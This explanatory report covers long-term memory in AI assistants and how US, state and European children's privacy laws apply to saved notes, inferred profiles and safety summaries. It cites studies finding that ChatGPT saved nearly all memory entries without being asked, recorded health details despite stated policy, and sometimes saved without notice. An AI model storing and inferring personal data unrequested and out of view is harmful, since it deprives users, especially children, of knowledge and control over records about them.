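# Long-Term Memory in AI Assistants and Children's Data Protection Rules

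## What an AI assistant keeps about a child

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions, help with schoolwork and hold open-ended conversations. The first versions started each conversation without any information from earlier ones. Most assistants now have long-term memory, which lets them use information about a user from past conversations. An assistant may keep short notes about the user, search old conversations, or build a profile of the user's interests and moods. Companies present this as a convenience, since users no longer have to explain their circumstances each time.

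When a user is under 18, children's data protection rules in Europe, Britain, the United States and elsewhere require companies to collect little data, keep it briefly and begin with protective settings. An AI assistant's memory, however, becomes more useful the more it holds. Anyone judging a memory feature, such as a regulator, an auditor or a company's data protection officer, needs to know exactly what the company stores, in what form, and how much of it the child can see.

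In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 14-year-old starts using a general-purpose assistant for maths homework and gradually for other things. By spring the assistant holds eight items: the child's first name, school year, current maths topic, dyslexia, a panic attack at school, the parents' separation, football training times, and the note "lonely, seeks reassurance". The child typed the first seven, and the system inferred the last.

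### How stored text becomes memory

The language model, the component that writes the answers, does not learn during a conversation. Its parameters, the numbers set in training, do not change. For each answer, the application gives the model a block of text containing the provider's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the new message and any stored information about the user that the application has selected. The model can take only a limited amount of text into account for one answer, called its context window. A fact about the child that is not in the window cannot affect the answer unless the model learned it in training.

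In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) described the simple design of the first version of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had added a tool called "bio" to the instructions that ChatGPT receives at the start of every conversation. Whatever the model wrote to that tool appeared as text in later conversations.

Suppose the 14-year-old types that simultaneous equations make no sense, that short steps help because of dyslexia, and that they had a panic attack at school yesterday. The application puts the message in the context window, the model writes a reply, and the provider saves both in its conversation log. While answering, the model may also save a note through the bio tool, perhaps "User has dyslexia and prefers short steps". A second system may process the same conversation later. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes a background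 process that draws on many conversations at once and keeps a running account of the user. When the child opens a new chat the next week and asks about graphs, the application places the note, and perhaps some details from the old conversation, alongside the question, and the model explains them in short steps.

The same message can also end up in two other places, for reasons unrelated to convenience. One is a safety record. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specialised model writes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, so that ChatGPT can recognise a risk that only shows across several conversations. A panic attack alone seems to fall outside those categories, but a child who mentions one may well go on to say something that falls within them. OpenAI reports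 a 39% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations. Its own evaluators rated the summaries 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some of these notes contain mistakes about people in distress.

A child's chats can also end up in training data. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Memory is text stored outside the model, so a company can filter it, set it to expire or delete it without changing the model. But deleting a chat does not change a model that has already learned from it.

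### What the user can see

Two OpenAI help articles, *Memory in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, cover most of these six kinds of record for ChatGPT.

| Record | What it holds | What the user can see | After the user deletes the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | Short notes that the assistant stores and reuses | The list of notes, in settings | The note stays until the user deletes it as well |
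| History recall | Material from past chats that the assistant searches or summarises for a new answer | The old chats, and sometimes a source link under an answer | The chat is no longer there to search |
| Inferred profile | Conclusions about traits, moods or interests that go beyond what the user said | A high-level summary, which may leave things out | The conclusion can remain in the summary |
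| Conversation log | The full text of each chat | The chat history | The chat leaves the user's view at once; permanent deletion should follow within 30 days, with exceptions |
| Safety record | Notes on signs of serious danger | OpenAI describes no way to view it | OpenAI says only that it keeps the notes for "a limited time" |
| Training data | Chats and remembered information in use for model improvement | The on/off switch | A model that has already learned from the chat does not change |

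The exceptions for conversation logs cover security needs, legal obligations, and chats from which OpenAI has already removed identifying details and the link to the account. A user who wants OpenAI to keep less data can open a temporary chat, which doesn't create or update memories, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

A child is likely to misunderstand several of these controls. A 14-year-old might well choose "Don't mention this again" after the assistant brings up the parents' separation at a bad moment. That option makes future references less likely but doesn't delete the information at its source. Switching memory off leaves the old chats in place and doesn't stop the limited safety uses. If the child switches memory on again, ChatGPT may draw new memories from the old chats. OpenAI explains separately that turning off model training doesn't delete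 any chats either.

The screens also show less than the system holds. OpenAI states that the memory summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary, and that the sources under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of five commercial assistants, separates visible memory, which users can inspect, from internal memory, which may stay hidden. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on material the child did not type, including uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. If a child uploads an educational psychologist's report for help with one paragraph, that report could also be a source.

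Product labels don't reliably identify which records an assistant keeps. ChatGPT's settings may show "Memory summary", "Saved memories" or "Reference chat history" depending on the account, and the newer background process combines recalled details and inferences in a single summary. An auditor does better to ask for each of the six records by its function.

### The data protection terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and laws elsewhere use close equivalents.

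Personal data is any information that relates to a person who can be identified, either directly or by combining it with other information. All eight items qualify because the provider stores them under a user's account. Even the fact that this user is studying simultaneous equations is personal data. Inferences also count, including wrong ones. The parents' separation is also personal data about them, though they may never have used the assistant. The GDPR gives stronger protection to special category data, which includes information on health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The panic attack falls into this category, and on most readings dyslexia does too.

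Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests, behaviour or health. A note that describes a child as "lonely, seeks reassurance" is a clear example. A note that the child has football on Tuesdays is not profiling by itself, but it becomes part of profiling once a system combines it with other notes to work out what the child is like.

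Data minimisation is the duty to collect and use only the personal data that a stated purpose needs, so what a company may collect depends on how it states the purpose. If the purpose is "explaining maths at the right level", the assistant needs a few of the eight items. A loose purpose such as "knowing the user" could justify all eight and any number more, which leaves a regulator little to test against.

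Storage limitation is the duty to keep personal data no longer than necessary for its purpose. The eight items go out of date at different rates. The maths topic is out of date within weeks, the training times within a season, and the school year every summer. The panic attack will always be a true past event, but within a month it may be misleading as a description of the child.

A default setting is the state a feature is in until somebody changes it, so it applies to every child who never opens the settings menu.

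### From a list of notes to a background process

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced on 13 February that the company was testing saved memories with a small portion of free and paying users. OpenAI gives April as the launch date. By September, both free and paying users had the feature and saw a notice when ChatGPT updated a memory. OpenAI said at the outset that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked it to.

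The larger change came on 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations. Plus and Pro subscribers got this feature first, and free users received a lighter version from 3 June. Until then, users could read every entry the assistant would reuse and delete any of them. The new feature offered no comparable list. Willison (2025) objected to it in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*.

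In *Dreaming*, OpenAI explained that the April 2025 update had also introduced the first version of its background process. The 2026 version handles much more of the memory work and updates notes as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement that the user went there in July 2026. This prevents bad answers based on stale notes, but it isn't storage limitation, because the system keeps the fact and changes only its tense. If the process treated a note about a child's panic attack the same way, the note would become a dated entry in the child's history.

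By mid-2026, AI assistants usually had memory on by default. Mistral's is the only exception among the seven that Jarin and colleagues list (ChatGPT, Replika, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Mistral and Grok). OpenAI now tells users that memory can include sensitive information they share, and suggests a non-personalised temporary chat to anyone who does not want that.

### How many minors use assistants, and for what

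The newest US national figures come from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which reports a representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. Even so, 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, as had 73% of 13-year-olds. About a quarter of 9- to 12-year-olds (26%) and 47% of teenagers used one at least weekly. A provider that assumes all its users are at least 13 is therefore wrong about many of them, and its memory feature runs on those children's accounts too unless something else stops it.

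How often minors turn to assistants with personal matters is much less certain, because the surveys ask different questions of different groups.

- Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) gives the lowest figures. Of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 whom it surveyed in autumn 2025, 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Far more, according to Pew Research Center, had used one to search for information (57%) or for schoolwork (54%).
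- In Ontario, Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students* reports, about 21% of 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12 had asked a chatbot for help with feelings or for advice on relationships. The survey ran from May 2025 to March 2026.
- A survey by the Jed Foundation, a US suicide prevention charity, gives the highest. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), nearly two-thirds of its 5,500 students used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

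The last figure is not a reliable national estimate. The Jed Foundation gathered its answers from 21 schools and districts that had enrolled with the charity, and its question covered companionship and ordinary stress as well as emotional support. A safer working estimate is that between one in eight and one in five minors have sought emotional help from a chatbot.

These surveys all count uses and don't measure what minors disclose. A child can reveal a good deal without looking for emotional support, as the message about simultaneous equations showed. The interviews give some idea of what minors disclose. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR he had been so scared of failing a chemistry test that he "kept asking ChatGPT" whether he would be OK.

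### What real memory entries contain

Direct evidence of what an assistant writes down comes from adults. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT accounts. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States, through Prolific, a platform for research participants. Each had used the GDPR's right of access to get a copy of their ChatGPT data, which they then donated. The researchers searched the files for every memory update by ChatGPT's bio tool and traced each one to the message that triggered it. The entries came from 1,058 conversations by 65 of the participants.

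The researchers found that users did not initiate 96% of the entries and that 28% of the entries contained personal data. These have become the standard figures on the subject, and Jarin and colleagues cite both. Each figure depends on how the researchers measured it.

To arrive at the 96% figure, Dash and colleagues searched the triggering messages for words such as "remember", "store", "save" and "forget", and found an explicit request behind only 84 entries. The search would have missed a request such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", so the true share of unrequested entries is probably a little lower. It can't be much lower, because Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, still classed 95% of entries as automatic after a looser search that covered several languages and allowed for misspellings. Their data comprised 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria,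 Brazil and Pakistan. In both studies the model saved nearly all entries without an explicit request, which fits poorly with OpenAI's account in *Dreaming* that saved memories "relied on strong cues", where its example of a cue is an instruction to remember something.

The 28% figure is less reliable, and for legal purposes it is almost certainly too low. Dash and colleagues gave another model, GPT-4o, the GDPR's definitions and had it label the entries. On a sample of 100, its labels matched those of the human annotators 74% of the time on average. The definition is a more serious problem. On the ordinary reading of the GDPR, a note such as "User likes Nirvana" is personal data when it is attached to an account, because it relates to an identifiable person. The same is true of nearly every other entry. The 28% is better read as the share of entries that are recognizably personal from their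 text alone, most commonly names and details of economic or social identity.

Other results in the study matter more for a child's account. The model identified special category data in only 7% of entries, but 54% of participants had at least one such entry, and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI said in its documentation at the time that ChatGPT would not proactively remember sensitive information. The model also identified information about the person's state of mind in 52% of all entries, usually a wish or a goal and less often an emotion. One such entry, "User has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family", suggests that the last of the 14-year-old's eight items is plausible.

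GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's full history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One entry, "User likes Nirvana", was inferred from a request for bands like Nirvana. That kind of inference is harmless when it concerns music. But a system that infers in the same way from a frightened boy's repeated questions about a chemistry test will record "seeks reassurance", and he has no particular reason to know that the entry exists.

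Zaman and Hoque's finding that 41% of memory entries contain health disclosures needs correcting. Their own risk scores put 82% of entries at no health privacy risk, which leaves 18% as the better figure to use. Well over half of the supposed health disclosures were notes on things like age, gender or occupation, and the classifier probably counted ordinary biographical facts as health information. In their own tests, Zaman and Hoque also found that ChatGPT did not always show a notice when it saved something to memory.

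Neither study includes anyone under 18, and both examined the older saved notes, which OpenAI has since replaced with a background process. They therefore can't show how often an assistant records a child's health or family troubles today. But Zaman and Hoque give examples, though no count, of a question about a passing symptom being saved as an ongoing condition. If this happened to the 14-year-old, "had a panic attack at school yesterday" would become "User has panic attacks", and the assistant would use that in every conversation where it seemed relevant.

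## What United States law requires of stored conversations

In the United States, federal law protects a 14-year-old's stored conversations far less than a 12-year-old's. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), enacted in 1998, gives parents control over what companies collect online from children under 13. No equivalent federal law covers teenagers, so their protection depends on the state they live in.

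The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, applies COPPA through the COPPA Rule. The agency amended the Rule in April 2025 and explained its reasons in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which set a deadline of 22 April 2026, now past, for companies to comply with nearly all of the changes. The amended Rule has no term for an assistant's memory, and most of its provisions fit registration forms, cookies and games better than open-ended conversation.

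### Which services the Rule covers

The *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, applies to a commercial service if it is directed to children or if its operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child. To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC considers its subject matter, animated characters, advertising and audience. A reading tutor with a cartoon owl would almost certainly count as directed to children, and its operator would have to treat every user as a child. If a service is directed to children but they are not its main audience, the operator may ask users their age and apply the Rule only to those who identify as under 13.

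Whether COPPA applies to a general-purpose assistant mostly depends on whether its operator has actual knowledge that a user is under 13. The Rule doesn't define this term, but the FTC's business guidance, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, explains that operators have actual knowledge if they ask for and receive information that allows them to determine a user's age, such as a date of birth at registration. The FTC does not expect general-audience services to investigate further. A 10-year-old who enters a false birth year can therefore use an assistant without COPPA applying. This probably happens often, given how many children under 13 use chatbots.

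Long-term memory makes it harder for a company to claim it doesn't know a user is a child. Suppose an assistant asks what grade the user is in, the child answers "fifth", and the system saves a note. The company has asked for and received something close to an age. It is unsettled whether a note that software wrote and no employee read counts as the company's knowledge, but a company whose assistant uses the note to tailor explanations to a 10-year-old has a weak argument that it didn't know. An auditor should search saved memories and inferred profiles for ages and school years, and ask what the company does when it finds one.

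Some companies have hesitated to check ages because the check itself collects personal information. According to *FTC Announces COPPA Policy Enforcement Statement, Forthcoming Rule Review* (Barlow, 2026), the FTC will not bring COPPA cases against companies for collecting information without a parent's prior consent if they collect it only to determine age and meet several conditions.

### What counts as a child's personal information

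Suppose the eight items belong to an 11-year-old and the provider knows the child's age. The Rule covers identifiers such as a full name, an email address or a device number. It also covers any other details about the child or the child's parents that the operator collects online from the child and links to one of these identifiers. The child's account with the assistant normally includes such an identifier. The Rule clearly covers the dyslexia, the panic attack, the parents' separation and even the maths topic once the child has typed them, whether they are stored as saved memories or in old chats.

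COPPA is less clear about inferred profiles. During the 2025 revision, a consumer group asked the FTC to state that inferences about a child are personal information, and industry groups asked it to confirm that they are not. The FTC kept the existing wording and said only that COPPA doesn't cover inferences a company draws from sources other than the child. A profile entry such as "Lonely, seeks reassurance" comes from the child's own messages, so that exclusion doesn't apply. A company could still argue that it generated the conclusion and never collected it. It would be easier for a regulator to focus on the messages, because drawing a conclusion from them is a use, and the COPPA Rule requires notice and consent for uses.

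For the 11-year-old's account, the main duties work out as follows.

| Duty under the Rule | Saved memories | History recall | Inferred profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a parent's consent first | Before the assistant saves any note | Before it stores the chats, and again if searching them is a new use | Before it uses the child's messages to draw conclusions |
| Let the parent review the information | The whole list of notes | The stored chats | Disputable for the conclusion itself |
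| Delete when the parent directs it | Every note, including notes from chats the child has already deleted | The chats and any searchable copy | Clear for the messages, disputable for the conclusion |
| Set a time for deletion | Each note needs an end date | The chats need an end date | Clear for the messages, disputable for the conclusion |

### Parental consent and its exceptions

The Rule accepts several methods of obtaining verifiable parental consent, including a signed form, a card transaction that notifies the account holder, a video call with trained staff, and a comparison of the parent's face with photo identification. An operator that does not disclose the child's information to others may use an email or text message with a further confirmation step.

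Before a parent consents, the operator must provide a notice that sets out the items of personal information it intends to collect and how it intends to use them. An assistant's operator can't list every item in advance, as it could for a registration form, because it can't know that a child will mention a panic attack, for example. It can at most describe the kinds of information likely to come up and explain that the assistant will save notes, search old chats or draw conclusions. A parent who agreed only to a chat service has not agreed to any of these practices. The Rule also requires new consent for a material change, and switching from a visible list of notes to recall across every past conversation appears to be one.

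The exceptions to the consent requirement permit very little long-term memory. The most promising one lets an operator collect a persistent identifier, such as a device number, to support its internal operations, which include personalising content. State attorneys general asked the FTC to limit this personalisation to what the user controls, but the FTC declined. However, the operator may not collect any other personal information under this exception, so it does not cover stored conversations. The operator also may not use the identifier "to amass a profile on a specific individual", which is close to what a background memory process does.

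Another exception lets a service record a child's voice to answer a request, but the service must delete the recording immediately afterwards. A third allows collection to protect a child's safety, but only of names and contact details. It doesn't cover a summary of an 11-year-old's earlier statements about self-harm, so as the rule is written, the provider needs a parent's consent to keep one, which is probably not what anyone intended.

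### What parents can refuse and delete

A parent may review the personal information the operator has collected from the child, refuse further collection or use, and direct the operator to delete that information. The Rule gives the child no separate right to do these things.

To "delete" means to remove information so that the operator no longer maintains it in retrievable form and cannot retrieve it in the normal course of business. An assistant that removes a chat but still uses the saved note has not deleted the information. History recall makes deletion harder. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that developers may store past prompts and answers as embeddings, numerical representations that a chatbot can search for relevance, and that personal information in that form can be difficult to delete. Logs may also hold the hidden steps in which the assistant retrieved the information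 and put it back into a conversation. If the assistant can still retrieve the information about the child's panic attack from any of these copies, the company has not deleted it.

An operator may end the service for a child whose parent refuses collection or orders deletion, but Section 312.7 limits this power. It forbids an operator to make a child's participation in an activity depend on "disclosing more personal information than is reasonably necessary" for that activity. The FTC treats this as an outright prohibition, so a parent's consent doesn't make a violation lawful. An assistant can explain simultaneous equations without access to last month's chats, as ChatGPT did for everyone before 2024, so a parent's refusal of only the memory feature is a poor reason to close the child's account.

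Section 312.7 still fits assistants awkwardly, because it addresses services that demand information as a condition of entry, while an assistant mostly remembers what the child volunteered. It is a strong limit on memory that nobody can switch off but a weaker one on optional memory. Its effect also depends on what counts as the "activity". If the activity is help with homework, information about the parents' separation is plainly unnecessary, but an operator that defines it as talking to a companion who knows the child could claim to need almost anything. The FTC considered defining the term but decided against it. During that debate, kidSAFE, an industry programme that certifies COPPA compliance, reported that operators judge necessity feature by feature. A regulator should hold assistants to that approach, because it requires the company to justify memory separately from the chat.

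### The ban on indefinite retention

Section 312.10 affects memory more directly than any other amended provision. Personal information from a child "may not be retained indefinitely". An operator must collect it for specific purposes, keep it no longer than those purposes reasonably require, and then delete it. The operator's online notice must include a written retention policy that states those purposes, the business need for keeping the information and a timeframe for deleting it.

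Several businesses asked for exemptions. Epic Games wanted to preserve players' scores, communications and purchases, and kidSAFE wanted indefinite retention for some products with lifetime subscriptions. The FTC refused, but it allows a company to keep information for a set period after the child last uses the service if it has a business need and explains it in its policy. The agency had already treated indefinite retention as a violation, including in its cases over Amazon's Alexa and the education platform Edmodo.

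ChatGPT's saved notes stay until the user deletes them. Keeping notes about a user known to be 11 this way would be unlawful because there is no timeframe for deleting them. But the Rule does not prohibit keeping information for personalisation. The FTC dropped draft wording that would have barred retention for "a secondary purpose", and confirmed that personalising content can be a proper purpose if the operator's notice discloses that purpose, the business need and a deletion date.

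The text is unclear about when the period begins. If it begins at the child's last use, it never runs out while the child keeps using the assistant, and a note from age eight could be kept until the child turns 13. If a background process rewrites old notes, a company might also treat each rewritten note as new. The better reading is that whether a note may be kept depends on whether it still serves its purpose. A note about a maths topic from two years ago no longer helps to explain anything, whatever date the system has put on it.

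### Disclosure to other companies and AI training

Under the amended Rule, an operator needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral.

The separate consent requirement applies to disclosure to another company, so a provider that trains its own model on children's chats does not need that consent. It must still tell parents about the training, obtain their general consent and respect the retention limit. If an app built on another company's model sends that company a child's saved notes solely to get an answer, the disclosure is probably integral to the service and exempt from separate consent. If the company also trains on the notes, the app's operator needs the separate consent.

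### The gap from 13 to 17

None of these duties applies to the 14-year-old. Brookings' *Where kids' information goes in an AI world* notes that no similar federal consent requirement covers ages 13 to 17. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as breaking a promise to delete chats, whatever the user's age, but that power doesn't entitle a teenager to a deletion date or protective default settings. The Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act, which would regulate chatbots directly, are still bills in Congress.

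State privacy laws fill part of the gap. Brookings names Utah, Florida, Texas, Oregon, Maryland and California, and says some of their laws let people delete personal information or restrict the sale or sharing of minors' data. These rights help teenagers who know that a record exists. New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, goes further. When an operator knows that a user is between 13 and 17, it may process the user's data only if the user has given informed consent or the processing is strictly necessary for a listed purpose, such as providing the product the user requested. An operator that relies on necessity would have to show that the requested product includes memory, and a request for help with graphs is weak evidence of that.

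Age-appropriate design laws would suit memory better, since they regulate default settings. California's 2022 act covers services that people under 18 are likely to use. It requires high privacy settings by default and restricts profiling by default. But the technology trade group NetChoice challenged the act on free speech grounds, and a federal judge blocked it in September 2023 and again in March 2025. California appealed. Nebraska has a similar law, the Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act. Built In's *Top Tech Laws Taking Effect in 2026* lists it but warns that legal challenges make the future of the listed laws uncertain. A company should check the latest rulings before relying on or ignoring either act.

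COPPA is unlikely to override these state laws. Keller and Heckman's *Kids and Teens Privacy 2025 Look Back and 2026 Predictions* reports that courts have narrowed preemption, the principle by which COPPA overrides state law on the same subject, and that this has contributed to a growing patchwork of state laws.

### State chatbot laws

States have passed laws on chatbots much faster than on teenagers' data in general. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists 11 states with chatbot laws as of June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Hawaii followed in July.

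Most of this legislation is not mainly about privacy. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, originally required operators to tell known minors that they were talking to AI, remind them to take breaks and take measures against sexually explicit content. Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect on 1 January 2027, and *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes them as extending regulation to engagement and design. Some proposals would regulate data more closely. Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, includes limits on training and on collecting or sharing data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

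Memory can also determine whether a chatbot law applies. California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, read this as covering systems that can recall past interactions and meet a user's social needs, which probably includes some general-purpose assistants. New York's earlier companion law also refers to retaining data from prior interactions, as the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* notes. A company that adds memory to a simple question-answering tool may therefore bring it under these laws.

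Two of the enacted laws, one in California and one in New York, regulate memory directly.

#### California: memory off by default

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, operators that allow children to use companion chatbots must disable persistent conversational memory by default. They must also determine every user's age or apply the protections to everyone, so an adult whose age the operator has not established would start with memory off too.

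The California law relies partly on an age signal that operating systems and app stores will pass to app developers. The signal places each user in one of four age brackets, the lowest being under 13. Requesting the signal and receiving "under 13" matches the FTC's description of actual knowledge, because the developer has asked for and received the user's age range. The signal could therefore bring many more accounts under COPPA for assistants that children reach through an app.

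A California Assembly committee analysis, written before the bill became law, defined persistent conversational memory in terms of a chatbot's use of "information or analysis". That wording is broad enough to cover inferred profiles as well as saved facts. But it concerns use, so a company could turn memory off and still keep the full conversation log. The analysis separately defined an "ephemeral mode" that would permanently delete conversations within 48 hours. An auditor should check the enacted definitions and not assume that a company stores no conversations because memory is off by default.

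#### New York: a ban on using personal matters from earlier sessions

New York's law takes effect sooner, on 1 January 2027, and is stricter. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature that an operator may not provide to minors. One is using information about the user's health or well-being, or "matters personal to the user", that the chatbot acquired from the user more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. The law covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It exempts some tools, such as customer service bots that can't respond on other topics. The law would cover ChatGPT on any ordinary reading.

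The law defines a protected minor as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. It avoids the loophole that a similar definition creates in COPPA, because an operator may provide the listed features only if it does not know the user to be a minor and has used an approved method to determine that the user is not one. A user's own statement of age is enough only when the user admits to being a minor. Until the check is complete, the operator has to treat a user of unknown age as protected.

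For the 14-year-old, the panic attack, the parents' separation and the note about loneliness would be off limits in the next session. The dyslexia probably would be too, even though the child benefits from shorter steps. The maths topic seems safe. Whether the assistant could use the football training times depends on how widely a court reads "matters personal to the user", a phrase the law doesn't define. Gluck told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that the law's categories are broadly worded and that the line between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behaviour is unclear.

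Like the California definition, this provision restricts use but not storage. A provider could keep a child's conversation log and still comply, as long as the assistant never drew on the personal parts of it later. LaCasse reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2026, she said chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health, which goes further than the text does.

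The ban also has no exception for safety. OpenAI's safety summaries appear to violate it when the user is a minor in New York, because they use mental health information from earlier sessions. The attorney general can issue regulations to carry out the law, and this conflict should be among the first issues they resolve. Until then, a provider must either give up a protective measure that appears to work or risk penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of any algorithm trained on it.

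A company that designs only for California's rules will not comply with New York's. In California, memory is off by default, but the law allows someone to turn it on. The New York text provides no setting, consent or parental permission that makes it lawful to use a minor's personal matters from an earlier session.

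## What European, British and other national rules require

The 14-year-old has far stronger rights in Europe than in most of the United States. The GDPR protects people of every age and calls for particular care with children. But it has no provision on assistants' memory and sets no deletion period in days, so an assessor must infer from its general duties what a company may save about this child.

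### Lawful basis and the age of consent

Under Article 6, a company needs a lawful basis for every use of personal data. Three are plausible for long-term memory: performing a contract with the user, pursuing the company's legitimate interests, and obtaining the user's consent.

The contract basis covers only data processing that the service cannot do without. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice found that personalised content was useful to a social network's users but did not appear necessary to perform its contract with them, because the company could offer an equivalent service without it. Much the same is true of memory in an assistant that could already explain graphs without it. The provider of a companion app that sells an ongoing relationship has a better argument that memory is necessary, although national contract law may not let it enforce the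 contract against a 14-year-old.

To rely on legitimate interests, the company must name an interest, show that memory is necessary for it, and weigh it against the user's interests, "in particular where the data subject is a child". A note about simultaneous equations could well pass this test, since it reveals little about the child, who would probably expect the assistant to remember it.

Consent requires a clear affirmative act, so a company can't rely on it for a feature that is already on when the child opens the account. Most assistants have memory on by default, and an assessor should ask their providers which other legal basis they use. Article 8 of the GDPR sets an age below which a child cannot consent alone to an online service's use of personal data. The age is 16 unless a member state lowers it, and the minimum is 13. It is 16 in Germany, 15 in France, 14 in Italy and 13 in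 Sweden. A 14-year-old can therefore consent to memory without a parent in Italy but needs a parent's authorisation in France, which the company must make reasonable efforts to check.

Article 8 applies only when a provider relies on consent, so a provider that relies on legitimate interests for the maths note doesn't need a parent's permission in any member state.

### Purpose, accuracy and storage

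Article 5 of the GDPR requires a company to specify its purposes before it collects personal data. In a 2013 opinion, Europe's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is too vague, and "knowing the user" is just as vague.

Purpose limitation also affects chats the company already holds, because a new history recall feature usually covers conversations from before it was introduced. Unless the user consents, the new purpose must be compatible with the old one. Under Article 6(4), the company must consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the user, and any safeguards. Searching last term's maths chats to explain this term's maths is close to the original purpose, but a child who described a panic attack to get advice that evening would hardly expect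 the message to shape answers six months later.

The accuracy principle requires a company to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. A note that records one panic attack as a recurring condition is inaccurate, even though the child reported the attack. Dash and colleagues found enough poorly supported entries that a company should look for such errors itself. It cannot rely on the child to find them if the settings page shows only a high-level summary. The child's right of access under Article 15 covers the personal data itself, including inferences that the summary leaves out.

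The GDPR lets a company choose how long to store personal data but requires it to tell users the period or how it decides the period. The regulation's recitals call for the company to set time limits for erasure or periodic review. A company that keeps each note until the user deletes it shifts that duty to the user, even when the user is 14.

### Why a panic attack is harder than a maths topic

Article 9 prohibits processing health data and other special category data unless a listed exception applies. For a commercial memory feature, the only realistic exception is explicit consent. Legitimate interests and contract, which might support a note about maths, aren't on the list.

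The company can therefore save "studying simultaneous equations" without asking anyone, based on its own assessment of the balance of interests. To save "had a panic attack at school", it needs the child's explicit consent to that use. In France or Germany, a parent must also authorise that consent, and asking the parent could reveal what the child told the assistant in private. The recitals exempt preventive and counselling services for children from parental consent, but a general-purpose assistant is unlikely to qualify, so the company's simplest lawful option is not to save the note about the panic attack.

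The Court of Justice held in the Meta case that the prohibition on processing special category data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company set out to obtain it. ChatGPT had saved health details about many of the adults in Dash and colleagues' study, although OpenAI says it tries to avoid this. Inferences can also count, since the court held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a person's sexual orientation is special category data. "Lonely, seeks reassurance" is borderline by itself because loneliness is not a diagnosis, but a profile that also records a panic attack describes a child's mental health.

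The law has not settled how Article 9 applies to the conversation log. A company cannot stop a child from typing a sensitive sentence, and it has to store the message to show it in the chat history. On a strict reading, every general-purpose chatbot breaks Article 9 daily. The company might cite a 2019 ruling in which the court applied the prohibition to search engines only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities. That argument is fair for the log but much weaker for a saved memory, because the company's own model selected the sensitive fact and saved it for reuse.

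According to the Meta judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set. The same reasoning could apply to a single running summary, updated in the background, that mentions both football training and a panic attack, so a provider has good reason to keep health information out of it.

Dyslexia is the hardest of the eight items because it is probably health data, yet the child benefits if the assistant remembers it. When it comes up, the assistant could ask whether to save that one fact and explain how it would be used. A yes would be much closer to explicit consent than turning on a general memory setting, although some countries would still require a parent's authorisation.

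### Protection by default and the impact assessment

Article 25 of the GDPR requires a company to ensure that, by default, it processes only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This covers how much data the company collects, how extensively it uses the data, how long it stores it and who can access it. If the purpose is to answer a user's current question, memory from previous months is mostly unnecessary and should be off by default. Defining the purpose as remembering the user would be too broad, because it would justify any default.

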